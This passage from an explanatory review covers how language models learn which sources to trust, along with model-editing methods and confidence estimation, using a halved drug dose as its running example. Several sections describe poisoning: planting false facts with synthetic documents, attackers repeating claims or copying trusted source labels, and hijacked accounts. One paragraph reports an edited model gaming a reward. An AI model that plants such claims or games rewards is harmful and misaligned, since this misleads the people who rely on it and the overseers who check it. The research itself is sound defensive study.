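The model made 20 passes through the data in the first stage and 10 in the second. For people in the first stage, the researchers trained the model on five of the six questions and tested it on the sixth. For people in the second stage, they tested it on all six. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new aliases, tags and groups.

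By the end of the first stage, the model answered test questions about an alias better if it had seen a reliable definition than if it had seen none. It did slightly worse with an unreliable definition than with none. Even after 20 passes over a source that was always wrong, the model had not learned to ignore that source completely.

In the second stage, the model saw no questions that could reveal whether a definition was right. It still answered questions about aliases with the reliable tag more accurately than questions about aliases with the unreliable one. The gap was small but statistically clear on ordinary questions, and it widened when the researchers asked for the person directly, as in "What is the name of xyz?"

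This second gap is the evidence that the learning itself had changed. The people and aliases were new, so the model couldn't have learned anything about them in the first stage. The tags were random strings that didn't appear in the test questions. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the two kinds of definition differently, and the training loss was almost identical for both, so the model learned to predict their text about equally well. The first stage must therefore have moved the weights to a point from which training on a reliable definition had more effect on later answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and some algorithms search for such starting points deliberately, but here ordinary training produced one.

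### When the effect appears

In the main experiment, definitions with the first tag were always right and those with the second were always wrong. No real source is that consistent, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition was right. When the tags predicted nothing, the model treated definitions with either tag alike and relied on whether they fitted the questions. The better the tags predicted, the more the model's treatment of the two sets of definitions differed.

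The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable in a Pythia model with one billion weights. It also appeared in larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The results were less clear for T5, a model with a different design. There seemed to be an effect when the researchers trained T5 in a single stage on facts about famous people, though the model's accuracy was falling at the time. There seemed to be none in two-stage training on facts about books and films. Size may help partly because a model must have learned who Socrates was before it can detect that a definition is wrong.

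The effect was clear when the person's name came last in the definition, and mostly absent otherwise. This fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model might therefore give a pharmacist's statement extra weight if she wrote "the drug's maximum dose is 20 mg", but not if she wrote "20 mg is the maximum dose of the drug".

The researchers also found a weak version of the effect in a small network they trained from scratch on questions about lists of numbers, and a version in an image model that read grids of handwritten digits. The effect therefore doesn't depend on anything a language model has learned about trust from human writing.

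### Two possible mechanisms

One proposed mechanism concerns gradients. Let g_D be the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_Q the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias. For a small training step on the definition, the loss on the question becomes approximately

L_Q(θ − η g_D) ≈ L_Q(θ) − η g_D · g_Q

The product g_D · g_Q is large when both gradients are long and point in similar directions. In that case, learning the definition also helps the model answer the question. If the product is zero, the model can memorize the definition without getting better at answering the question.

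Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients for the people in the second stage before the model had trained on any of them. The gradients of definitions and questions pointed in more similar directions for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. This explains how an update can have more effect with the reliable tag, but not why the first stage produced the difference. One suggestion is that training on small batches favours weights at which the gradients of different examples agree. The effect weakened as batches grew and practically disappeared when a batch contained all the data, but this is weak evidence because the models also did worse overall with large batches.

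The other proposed mechanism is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, and learn in the first stage to draw mainly on the reliable ones when it answers questions. It would then store new definitions with the reliable tag in the way that it already draws on for answers.

To test this, the researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. They used the probes to identify which tag had introduced an alias while the model processed a question about that alias. This failed with the usual word order but worked when the alias came before the tag, although the preference for reliable definitions appeared with both orders. The model therefore probably doesn't retrieve a definition's source and then use the definition only if the source is reliable. It is still possible that the model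 uses a simpler form of retrieval, limited to the place where reliable definitions are stored. Krasheninnikov and colleagues regard the lack of a conclusive explanation as the main limitation of their work.

### A new source that did better than the reliable one

The second stage also included definitions with a tag that the model had never seen. On the direct question about an alias's name, these definitions had more influence than those with the reliable tag, although they should have had less if the model had learned to trust that tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result. When they trained the model on the data from both stages together, the reliable tag had more influence than the new one, as expected.

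The difference between the two familiar tags could therefore come largely from distrust of the bad source, with no added trust in the good one. That would still help against a source known to be bad. But a system that learns from its users constantly gets new accounts, and an attacker can open another whenever the model has learned to discount the last one. In the earlier record of sources' errors, a new source started with an estimate of 50%, which rose only if the source proved reliable, but in this experiment a source with no record had more influence on some questions than one with a perfect record.

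### Training with the source written in

Most developers leave the source out of the training text. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models judge information, points out that models see documents without their sources and often one at a time, so any ability to tell sources apart has to come mainly from superficial features of style. Developers can give models a clearer clue by writing the source at the start of each document.

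Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies to test whether labelling useful text helps a model store the facts in it. A model trained only on the biographies, with each fact appearing 100 times, stored about one bit of information per weight. When they added seven tokens of junk text for every useful one and kept the 100 appearances per fact, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When they also put a special token at the start of every useful text, capacity was only a factor of two lower than without junk.

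Nobody told the model what the token meant. It learned from the data that texts marked with the token were worth storing. But they were worth storing only in the sense that their facts recurred often, and the junk did not contain competing claims about the same people. A token marking a forum that repeated the same false dose thousands of times might therefore have helped the model memorise that dose.

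Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, each page began with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. They computed the loss only on the page's text, so the model didn't have to predict the name. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. The table shows average scores on ten tests for a model with 1.6 billion weights.

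| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Ordinary | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Website names for the first 90% | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Scrambled website names for the first 90% | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Website names throughout | 160 billion | 50.3 |

Training with labels gave the same average score as ordinary training on 50% more data. Scores rose 5.2 points on one set of science questions but fell slightly on three other tests. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but ordinary training on more data reached 37.8. Gao and colleagues had the resources to run each experiment only once, although labels also helped models of other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion weights, and models trained on two other collections of web text.

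The most informative result is that replacing a name such as "en.wikipedia.org" with a random string worked just as well. The benefit therefore didn't depend on information about a website's reputation, only on labels that showed which pages came from the same place. Short descriptions of a page's topic worked almost as well. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations, but their results don't show which is correct. The model may learn to give priority to useful sources, as the third view requires, or the labels may simply help it organise a large and varied collection without ranking sources by quality.

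Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the labels are missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages whose underlying rules the researchers controlled. Models trained with labels were worse at working out from a short prompt what kind of text they were reading, though they caught up as the prompt got longer. The same problem could arise with a text as short as a nurse's one-line remark about a dose.

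### How training sets a model's trust in its context

A model also has to weigh the text in its context against its pretrained knowledge when the two conflict. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied what determines the balance. They trained small networks from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people, which gave each person's birth date, birthplace, university and subject. They then tested whether the networks could recall these facts and read facts about unfamiliar people from the context, and which source the networks followed when the context contradicted what they had learned.

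When each fact appeared only once in a document, the networks learned to recall facts but not to read them from the context. When each document stated every fact twice in different words, they learned to do both, because the second statement was easy to predict from the first. But when the context contradicted their training data, these networks almost always followed the context, even for facts they had learned very well. Their training documents had never contradicted themselves, so copying from earlier text had always worked.

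The researchers then changed 1% of the details in the first statement of each fact to random wrong values. The networks still followed the context early in training, but increasingly followed their weights as their recall improved. Copying the earlier statement was now right only about 99% of the time, so the weights were a better guide for any fact that a network could recall more reliably than that.

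As a side effect of this change, the networks used the context less and became worse at reading it once they could answer nearly everything from memory. They kept much more of that ability when a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, as in real text, because memory didn't help with the rare ones. The table shows how many questions about unfamiliar people the networks answered correctly from the context at the end of training.

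| Wrong details in the first statement | All people equally common | A few common, most rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When the training data had both the errors and the uneven frequencies, the networks tended to rely on their weights for the people who appeared most often and on the context for those who appeared least. Kim and colleagues found that Pythia with 6.9 billion weights developed similarly across its saved versions. They warn that developers who remove repetition and errors from training data too thoroughly may damage this balance.

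Later training can reverse a model's preference between its weights and the context. Before Pythia was trained to follow instructions, it gave the answer from its weights in 86.8% of conflicts and the answer from the context in 5.3%. After that training, the figures were 18.3% and 77.7%. For OLMo, another open model with about 7 billion weights, the share of answers from its weights fell from 55.1% to 21.4%. If the drug's 40 mg limit behaved like the facts in this test, the original Pythia would usually have kept to 40 mg after a user's remark, and the tuned version would usually have switched to 20 mg, even though the regulator had done nothing in the meantime.

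This partly supports the third view. Training teaches a model how reliable earlier text tends to be, even when only a small share of that text is wrong. But these documents didn't name any sources, so the networks learned one general level of trust for all context, when a pharmacist and an anonymous account need different levels.

### Larger models and more realistic documents

*Taken out of context* (2023) found the same preference for reliable sources with a different design. A reliable and an unreliable source made conflicting claims about what various chatbots did. Examples of some chatbots' behaviour matched the reliable source's claims, and the researchers tested the model on chatbots for which it had seen no examples. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models absorbed more from reliable sources both in this study and in the one with tags. It explains the effect as abduction,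 or inference to the best explanation. If the examples keep matching one source's claims, the best explanation is that this source is reliable.

Both studies used artificial texts in which the examples showed clearly which source was right. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used documents closer to ordinary ones and found that the credibility of the source had almost no effect. The researchers taught models false facts, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, by training them on realistic documents that treated the facts as true. The main training sets had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers then had another model rewrite the documents in several ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to invented ones, and a third removed all names and affiliations. The models came to believe the false facts about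 equally in all three cases.

Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat. The models may have taken technical language as a sign of authority, as *The SMeL Test* might suggest, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. The belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the false fact directly than on who made the claim.

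The two results are compatible. In the experiment with tags, the first stage gave the model five chances per alias to check a definition against known answers. In *Believe It or Not*, nothing in the new documents contradicted the false fact, and the models could have learned only from their earlier training that some institutions are more reliable than others. Either that training had taught them little about reputations, or tens of thousands of agreeing documents were enough to override it. In either case, a model might also come to believe a planted claim about a drug.

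Training a model to learn well from updates has not solved the problem either. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) used meta-learning so that a single training step on a passage would help a model answer questions about it. Models trained this way on one set of questions showed little or no benefit on another. One model's accuracy also fell from 57.2% with one update to 39.6% with 16. A model that learns which sources to trust about celebrities might likewise fail to apply that skill to drug doses.

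Small experiments may be a poor guide to large models. According to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, a small model may learn almost nothing from a good source that makes up a small part of its training data, but the amount learned jumps once models exceed a critical size. Discounting by source could similarly become much stronger as models grow, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect it to become more common with larger models and data sets. The largest language model in their experiments had 7 billion weights, and they leave tests on realistic training data to future work.

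### What this would do with the drug claim

An attacker who knows that a model trusts certain labels can copy them. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they put an invented address, www.factquizmaster.com, before a set of questions. The model that had trained with labels treated it much like a real trivia site, and invented addresses of this kind raised its average score slightly. Labels within a prompt are just as easy to copy. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found that describing a source as 90% reliable instead of 20% raised one model's adoption of the source's wrong answers from 1.3% to 58.6%. A developer could reserve a marker for each kind of source and have the system attach it, so that users couldn't type it themselves. This would stop a stranger from posing as the regulator, but it wouldn't stop someone who had taken over a pharmacist's account from posing as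 the pharmacist.

A reliable source can also be wrong. In the experiment with tags, when the tags were right about a definition 95% of the time, the model took in false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. It did so even though its training questions contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. If a trusted pharmacist confused two drugs with similar names, such a model might keep her figure despite good evidence against it. The Bayesian source model also gives her statement more weight, but enough contrary evidence can outweigh it.

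The discount doesn't stop an attacker from succeeding through repetition either, because it only makes each step smaller. If the model in the earlier two-token calculation took a tenth of the usual step for an anonymous account, an attacker would need 44 repetitions instead of four.

A model may also trust the wrong sources, because it can learn only which ones agree with the rest of its data, and that data may be wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent. A good source can look bad for the same reason. On the day the regulator halves the dose, its new label contradicts thousands of older pages, and a model that trains on all of them in random order can't easily tell that the label is newer.

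Learning whom to trust isn't enough to handle the hospital's local rule. The hospital may be entirely reliable about its own rule, so a model that trusts it would readily learn the 20 mg limit and might then apply it to patients elsewhere. To prevent this, the model would have to remember which hospital the rule came from when it answers. The failed probes suggest that, at least with the usual word order, the model in the tag experiment kept the content of a definition but didn't keep its source in a form that a simple test could find.

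Keeping everything in the weights also makes mistakes hard to undo. If an operator discovers that an attacker has controlled a trusted account since June, she can't list the account's claims and delete them, as she could with external memory, or look up how much the model trusted the account. Training the model on examples of the account's errors might make it more careful with the account's future statements, but the claims it had already absorbed would still be in the weights.

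## The view that single facts should be edited directly

Supporters of model editing think a claim in the weights can be easier to correct, because researchers can find the weights behind a single fact and rewrite only those. To change the drug's limit, a developer would take seconds to compute a small change to one or a few weight matrices, and the model would answer "20 mg" from then on. This would require no database search, sleep phase or long training run, and in theory the model's other answers would stay the same.

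*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) sets out four tests of a good edit. Suppose a developer edits a model to say that Michael Jordan plays baseball. The model should give "baseball" as his sport, including when the question is worded differently. It should still answer "basketball" for Kobe Bryant. It should also write normal sentences instead of repeating "baseball". Later papers call the first three properties reliability, generalisation and locality.

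### How ROME finds and rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, located facts by adding noise to a network's input and then restoring one internal state at a time. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single internal state from the first run. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points.

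Most of that effect came from feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers take in a subject's name and output its properties, which the attention mechanism later copies to the end of the sentence.

Their editing method, ROME, treats the last matrix W of such a layer as a memory of paired vectors. A key k represents the subject, a value v represents its properties, and multiplying the key by the matrix gives the value, Wk ≈ v. ROME adds one new pair, k\* and v\*:

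Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

For the drug, k\* is the layer's internal activity at the end of the drug's name, averaged over 50 versions of the text that each put a different short random opening before the name. To find v\*, ROME searches for a layer output that makes the model continue with "20 mg", while penalising changes to how it completes "The drug is a". The difference v\* − Wk\* is the correction that the layer's output needs. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys already in use and steers the change towards directions that seldom appear in those keys.

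The formula also implies that an edit changes the output for another subject, with key k, by the same correction multiplied by (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). In a toy example, keys have two components, C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal because old keys use the first component much more, and the drug's key is (1, 1). A common drug with the key (1, 0) then receives about 1% of the correction, compared with 50% without C. But a drug with a similar name and the key (1, 0.5) still receives about half of it.

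### From one fact to thousands

ROME requires the new pair to hold exactly. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, its successor MEMIT relaxes this to a least-squares fit, which balances errors on the old and new pairs and can add many facts at once. If K₁ contains the new keys and R the gaps between the desired values and the layer's current outputs, the change to the matrix is

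Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is λ times an average over the old keys, where λ is a number that sets how much the old associations count. A typical λ is 15,000. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, six in the model GPT-J.

For a single new key, this formula moves the layer's output a/(1 + a) of the way to the desired value, where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. This is the Kalman gain again, where a is the uncertainty of the old value and 1 is that of the new one. If a is 4, the output moves 80% of the way. If the developer makes λ four times as large, a falls to 1 and the output moves 50% of the way. A version of MEMIT could use a larger λ for a doubtful report than for a regulator's notice, to give the report less weight. But the published method uses the same λ for every edit, and a depends on how unusual the key is, not on the evidence for either dose.

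In 2022, MEMIT added 10,000 facts to GPT-J, which then gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. In use, however, corrections arrive one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that sequences of single edits with ROME or MEMIT increasingly changed neighbouring facts and erased earlier edits, though MEMIT erased just over a third as many as ROME.

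### Protecting the rest of the model

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent this damage with a projection. It multiplies the change Δ by a matrix P that removes every direction the old keys K₀ use, so that PK₀ = 0 and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer's output for every old key then stays exactly the same. In the toy example, if all other drugs had keys of the form (x, 0), the edit could act only through the second component and wouldn't affect them. But the drug with the key (1, 0.5) also uses the second component, and protecting it as well would leave no direction for the edit. Real layers have thousands of directions, which leaves more room for edits, but the projection can protect only what the sample of old keys represents.

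*WISE* (2024) leaves the original weights alone and stores edits in a separate copy of part of the network, called a side memory. A router sends questions that seem to concern an edit through the side memory and all others through the original weights. According to the paper, earlier methods could hardly achieve reliability, generalisation and locality together, a problem it calls the "impossible triangle". Like a database search, the router can fail to detect that a ward's treatment plan involves the drug.

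### Tests that supplied part of the answer

Papers on editing used to report success rates of around 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on questions that models had answered wrongly. After single edits to one Llama 2 model, the average success rate was 38.5%.

Much of the gap came from how researchers had tested the edits. For answers of several tokens, the older tests used teacher forcing, feeding the model the correct earlier tokens regardless of what it had produced. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. When the correct answer was "April 1st", one edited model produced "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". An older test would have scored only the first two words and marked them right. When Yang and colleagues let a Llama 3 model finish its answers, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%, and WISE's fell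 from 70.0% to 4.6%.

The table shows percentages for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE stores edits in an added module.

| | One edit, older test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in a row, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
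| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 |

A single ROME edit works fairly well even under realistic conditions. After 1,000 edits, ROME and MEMIT had ruined the model, while GRACE had preserved it by changing almost nothing. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but no method reached 30% at any batch size. A system that edits its weights after each user correction would quickly reach 1,000 edits.

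### EtCon's second stage

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EtCon*, argue that an edit can be present in the weights without showing up in what the model writes. They therefore train the model in two stages. In the first, they give the model the new answer, prompt it to write reasoning that leads there, and train five feed-forward layers on that text. The training stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.6 times its value before the edit, which limits how much one edit can change the model.

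The second stage is called consolidation, although it doesn't move anything from a fast memory to a slow one. The model writes eight complete answers to each question, and each receives a reward. Matching the new answer counts for 70% of the reward, and the rest depends on format, the absence of extra text and consistent reasoning. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

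Li and colleagues also added this stage to other methods. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the new answer to factual questions from the ZsRE set after 1,000 edits in a row.

| | Without consolidation | With consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| FT-M | 16.6% | 62.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 50.4% |

Consolidation needs the edit because it can reward only answers that the model already produces sometimes. If the model gives the new answer 0.1% of the time, that answer appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers. If an edit raises the rate to 5%, it appears in about a third of them.

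The full EtCon method reached 73.5% on this test, and between 59.6% and 75.1% across three sets of questions and two models. On Qwen2.5, with 7 billion weights, the score on a general exam fell only from 79.5% to 78.5%. In the same experiment, AlphaEdit's projection lowered the exam score to 23.0%, and the model answered none of the edited questions correctly. Li and colleagues ran the competing methods with their default settings, so careful tuning might have prevented this failure. EtCon's success rate also fell over longer sequences of edits, to 58.2% after 3,000.

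These results weaken the claim that a correction takes effect at once. EtCon's first stage takes about six seconds per edit, but in one test it raised the success rate only from 0.6% to 3.3%. The second stage took about an hour to come close to its final level. A hospital would have to wait for the next round of consolidation before relying on the new dose.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the edit is true. One test edit changed the citizenship of Fernando Santos, a Portuguese football coach, to American. When Li and colleagues left out the reward for consistency, the model reasoned that he was Portuguese, answered "United States of America" and then added a correction. The correction was right, though the researchers reasonably treat the response as gaming the reward, since they were measuring whether the edit had worked. If an edit gave a false dose, the same reward would train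 the model not to correct it.

### What a rational agent would change

Hase and colleagues argue that nobody has properly defined what an edited model should do, and that this is a deeper problem for editing than weak methods. They list twelve open problems, four of which apply directly to unchecked claims.

How much a new fact should change a model's other beliefs depends partly on its background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher Carl Hempel's raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so seeing a green apple should slightly support the claim that all ravens are black. How much it supports the claim depends on how many objects one thinks are still unseen. If the apple was the last of them, it settles the question, but if billions remain, it adds almost no support. Similarly, whether a halved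 dose limit for one drug should make a model doubt the limits for related drugs depends on its beliefs about why regulators cut doses. Researchers who test edits don't usually check such beliefs.

New information can also be consistent with many different answers. If a reliable source says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian or both something else. If the model learns only that the drug's limit is no longer 40 mg, the new limit could be 20 mg or 30 mg, or the regulator could have withdrawn the drug. ROME and MEMIT need a single target answer, so the developer would have to choose one.

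A third problem is that edit requests come without a source. Hase and colleagues point out that evaluations don't distinguish requests a model should accept from those it should refuse. A method gets a perfect reliability score by making every requested edit, which amounts to the Success postulate of AGM. Most tests reward methods for replacing true answers with false ones. Yang and colleagues avoided this by editing answers that were already wrong.

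Finally, as described earlier, they doubt that training teaches a model to revise its beliefs at all. They ask why a few training steps that make "Cowboy Carter" the likely name of Beyoncé's latest album should count as rationally updating what the model knows about her. But they mention one reason for hope, the finding by Krasheninnikov and colleagues that models can learn more from reliable sources.

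To measure how far edits fall short, they used the artificial texts about people, schools and jobs mentioned earlier. These texts contained ten noisy sentences about each of 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and at least six of the ten gave the main answer. Some facts depended on others. For instance, a person's place of education affected the probability of each occupation. They trained a model with 83 million weights on this text.

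Their sentence-counting Bayesian model then gave the right probabilities after each edit. For a fact that depends on another, it used

p(o_d | s, r_d) = Σ p(o_d | r_d, r_u, o_u) p(o_u | s, r_u)

Here s is the person, o_u is a possible place of education, o_d is an occupation, and r_u and r_d are the two relations. The sum runs over all places of education. Suppose that after an edit there is a 95% chance that someone attended university A and a 5% chance that she attended university B. If 60% of A's graduates and 10% of B's are politicians, the chance that she is a politician is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%. This calculation has the same form as Jeffrey's rule.

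The next table shows how often the language model's answer matched the Bayesian model's for the edits that should have changed the answer to a second question about the same person.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same person | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about someone else | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent kind of fact about someone else | 98% | 98% |

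In one case, the researchers changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that inference. The average error in the model's probabilities for dependent facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

These edits were excellent by the usual standards, because they always installed the new fact and hardly changed the model's answers about other people. But a method that changes nothing else also fails to update the facts that follow from the new one, and locality tests on unrelated facts can't detect that failure.

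The 1% figure comes from a very small model, which Hase and colleagues edited with a rank-one LoRA adapter, a method very similar but not identical to ROME. They accept that a larger model might do better. EtCon's results suggest that it would, though not by enough. On questions that take two steps of reasoning, the model was right 69.1% of the time with the old facts before editing, but only 24.2% of the time with the new ones after EtCon's edits.

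### Whether a model has beliefs to revise

Calling this a failure assumes that a model's answers ought to fit together. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether such coherence norms apply to language models. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a norm that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no norm of rationality applies to it.

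Coherence norms apply to beliefs, so whether they apply to a language model depends on whether it has beliefs. The fact that people can learn from a model doesn't show that it does, since people can also learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but they point out that not every representation is a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, but when someone imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant, the imagining isn't defective just because it is false.

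Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, because the purpose of its internal states is to help it predict the training data, which they can do even if they represent the world wrongly. If human raters then reward the model for truthful answers, its internal states also acquire the purpose of being true, and can count as beliefs. Coherence norms would therefore apply only to some language models. For models that do have beliefs, they propose measuring the strength of a belief by next-token probabilities rather than by what the model says.

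An edit aims only to make the model give the requested answer, true or false, so it is more like learning to predict text than like training for truthfulness. An edit that changes a drug's dose limit but not the overdose advice leaves the patient with wrong advice, whether or not the model has beliefs. If it has beliefs, the edit has made them incoherent; otherwise, the error is like a misprint in a reference book, and the people who maintain the model are responsible for finding it.

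### What a halved dose should change

Editing the drug's limit should change some answers, leave others the same and make a few less certain. The last column is a guess based on the tests above, none of which used drug doses.

| Question | Right response to the new limit | Likely result of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| What is the maximum daily dose? | Changes from 40 mg to 20 mg | Changes |
| How much can a patient safely take in a day? | Changes to 20 mg | Often changes |
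| Is 30 mg a day within the limit? | Changes from yes to no | Often stays yes |
| How many 10 mg tablets can a patient take in a day? | Changes from four to two | Often stays four |
| Does this treatment plan, which includes 30 mg of the drug, contain any risks? | The model should now mention the dose | Often no mention |
| What was the maximum last year? | Stays 40 mg | May change to 20 mg |
| What is the maximum for a drug with a similar name? | Stays the same | May change |
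| Does the drug have a serious side effect that doctors had missed? | Becomes somewhat more likely | Probably no change |

The fourth question needs only simple division, and a model that reasons step by step may get it right if it first recalls the new limit. The treatment plan is harder because nothing in the question prompts the model to recall a limit. ROME also writes the new value under a key taken from the drug's name, so a question that describes the drug without naming it may not activate the edit.

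ROME and MEMIT store a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the drug", "has a maximum dose of" and "20 mg". Unlike the external record, an edit has no fields for source, dates or access. It therefore can't keep the old limit for questions about last year or restrict a local rule to one hospital, unless the developer includes those conditions in the fact itself.

The last question has no agreed answer. A regulator might halve a dose because of a newly discovered side effect, or because a trial found that 20 mg works just as well. Experts could reasonably disagree about how likely each reason is. Hase and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to combine such judgements into one correct label, even for a simple claim. A developer also cannot check every consequence, because that would take unlimited time and computing power.

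### Edits for claims that someone has already checked

Supporters of editing can reply that much of this criticism is about judging credibility, which is a separate step from editing. A pharmacist, or a separate system, would compare the report with the regulator's label before a developer edited the model. On this view, an editing method should install whatever it receives, just as a database saves whatever an authorised user enters. Hase and colleagues partly agree. They would want a model to accept a claim that everyone trusted, however badly it fitted the model's other beliefs, and they expect developers normally to install only true claims.

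This is a good answer to the complaint about missing sources. It also suits the mathematics of MEMIT, which doesn't allow a batch to contain different objects for the same subject and relation. If one nurse reports a limit of 20 mg and another reports 30 mg, someone has to choose between them before the edit. A developer could also log every edit with its source. A ROME update consists of only two vectors, so it would take little memory to store and little compute to subtract later, although any edits made in the meantime would have been calculated for weights that included it.

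In practice, checking facts is harder to separate from editing them into a model. Meng and colleagues gave breaking news and recent user feedback as examples of what developers might want to add with MEMIT. Much of that information arrives unchecked, and if checking it takes days, being able to edit the model in seconds saves little time.

Checking the claim doesn't solve the other problems either. The regulator's notice may confirm the 20 mg limit without listing every answer that depends on it. A developer could edit those answers one by one, but she would have to think of them first, and the accumulating edits would gradually damage the model. Once the pharmacist has checked the claim, the system also has a dated record that it could put in external memory. The main advantage of an edit over that record is that the model doesn't have to look it up. This matters most for indirect questions,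 such as the one about the treatment plan, but edited models do worst on those questions.

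## Can a model's confidence be relied on, and does it survive new learning?

A system can't send every user's remark to a pharmacist for checking. It would take less work to use the model's own confidence. The system would readily accept a correction to a drug's limit when the model's confidence in its own answer is low, and require more evidence first when it is high. This works only if confident answers are usually right, and still are after the model has learned something new.

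### Four estimates of confidence

Token probability is the confidence estimate that takes the least extra computation, because the model already computes it. If the model gives the answer "40 mg" a probability of 0.4, the system can treat the model as 40% sure. That may be too low, since the model can also assign probability to other wordings of the same answer.

Stated confidence avoids the problem of wording. The system asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, and the model writes a number. This needs no access to the model's internals, but the number is itself generated text. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in early experiments that models that have only had pretraining are bad at producing this number.

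A third estimate measures how well a model's possible answers agree. Suppose a model might answer a question about the drug's limit in five ways:

| Wording | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "40 mg" | 0.40 | 40 mg |
| "40 milligrams" | 0.20 | 40 mg |
| "Forty mg a day" | 0.20 | 40 mg |
| "20 mg" | 0.15 | 20 mg |
| "20 milligrams" | 0.05 | 20 mg |

Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning and then measures how spread out the meanings are:

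H = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

Here c is a meaning and p(c) is its total probability. The two meanings have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if every answer meant the same thing, and 0.69 if the two meanings were equally likely. Without grouping, the five wordings have an entropy of 1.44, which would make the model look much less certain than it is. Wang and colleagues group two answers when a separate model judges that each implies the other. They use the probability of the most likely meaning, here 0.8, as the confidence, and call this self-consistency.

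The fourth estimate is a probe, the kind of simple classifier that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to look for a definition's source. A confidence probe computes

p(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the network's activity at one layer, w and b are numbers learned from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. A developer needs access to the model's internals to use one.

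### Calibration error, the Brier score and ranking

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about doses. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 26 (65%) are right. The expected calibration error puts answers with similar confidence into bins and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

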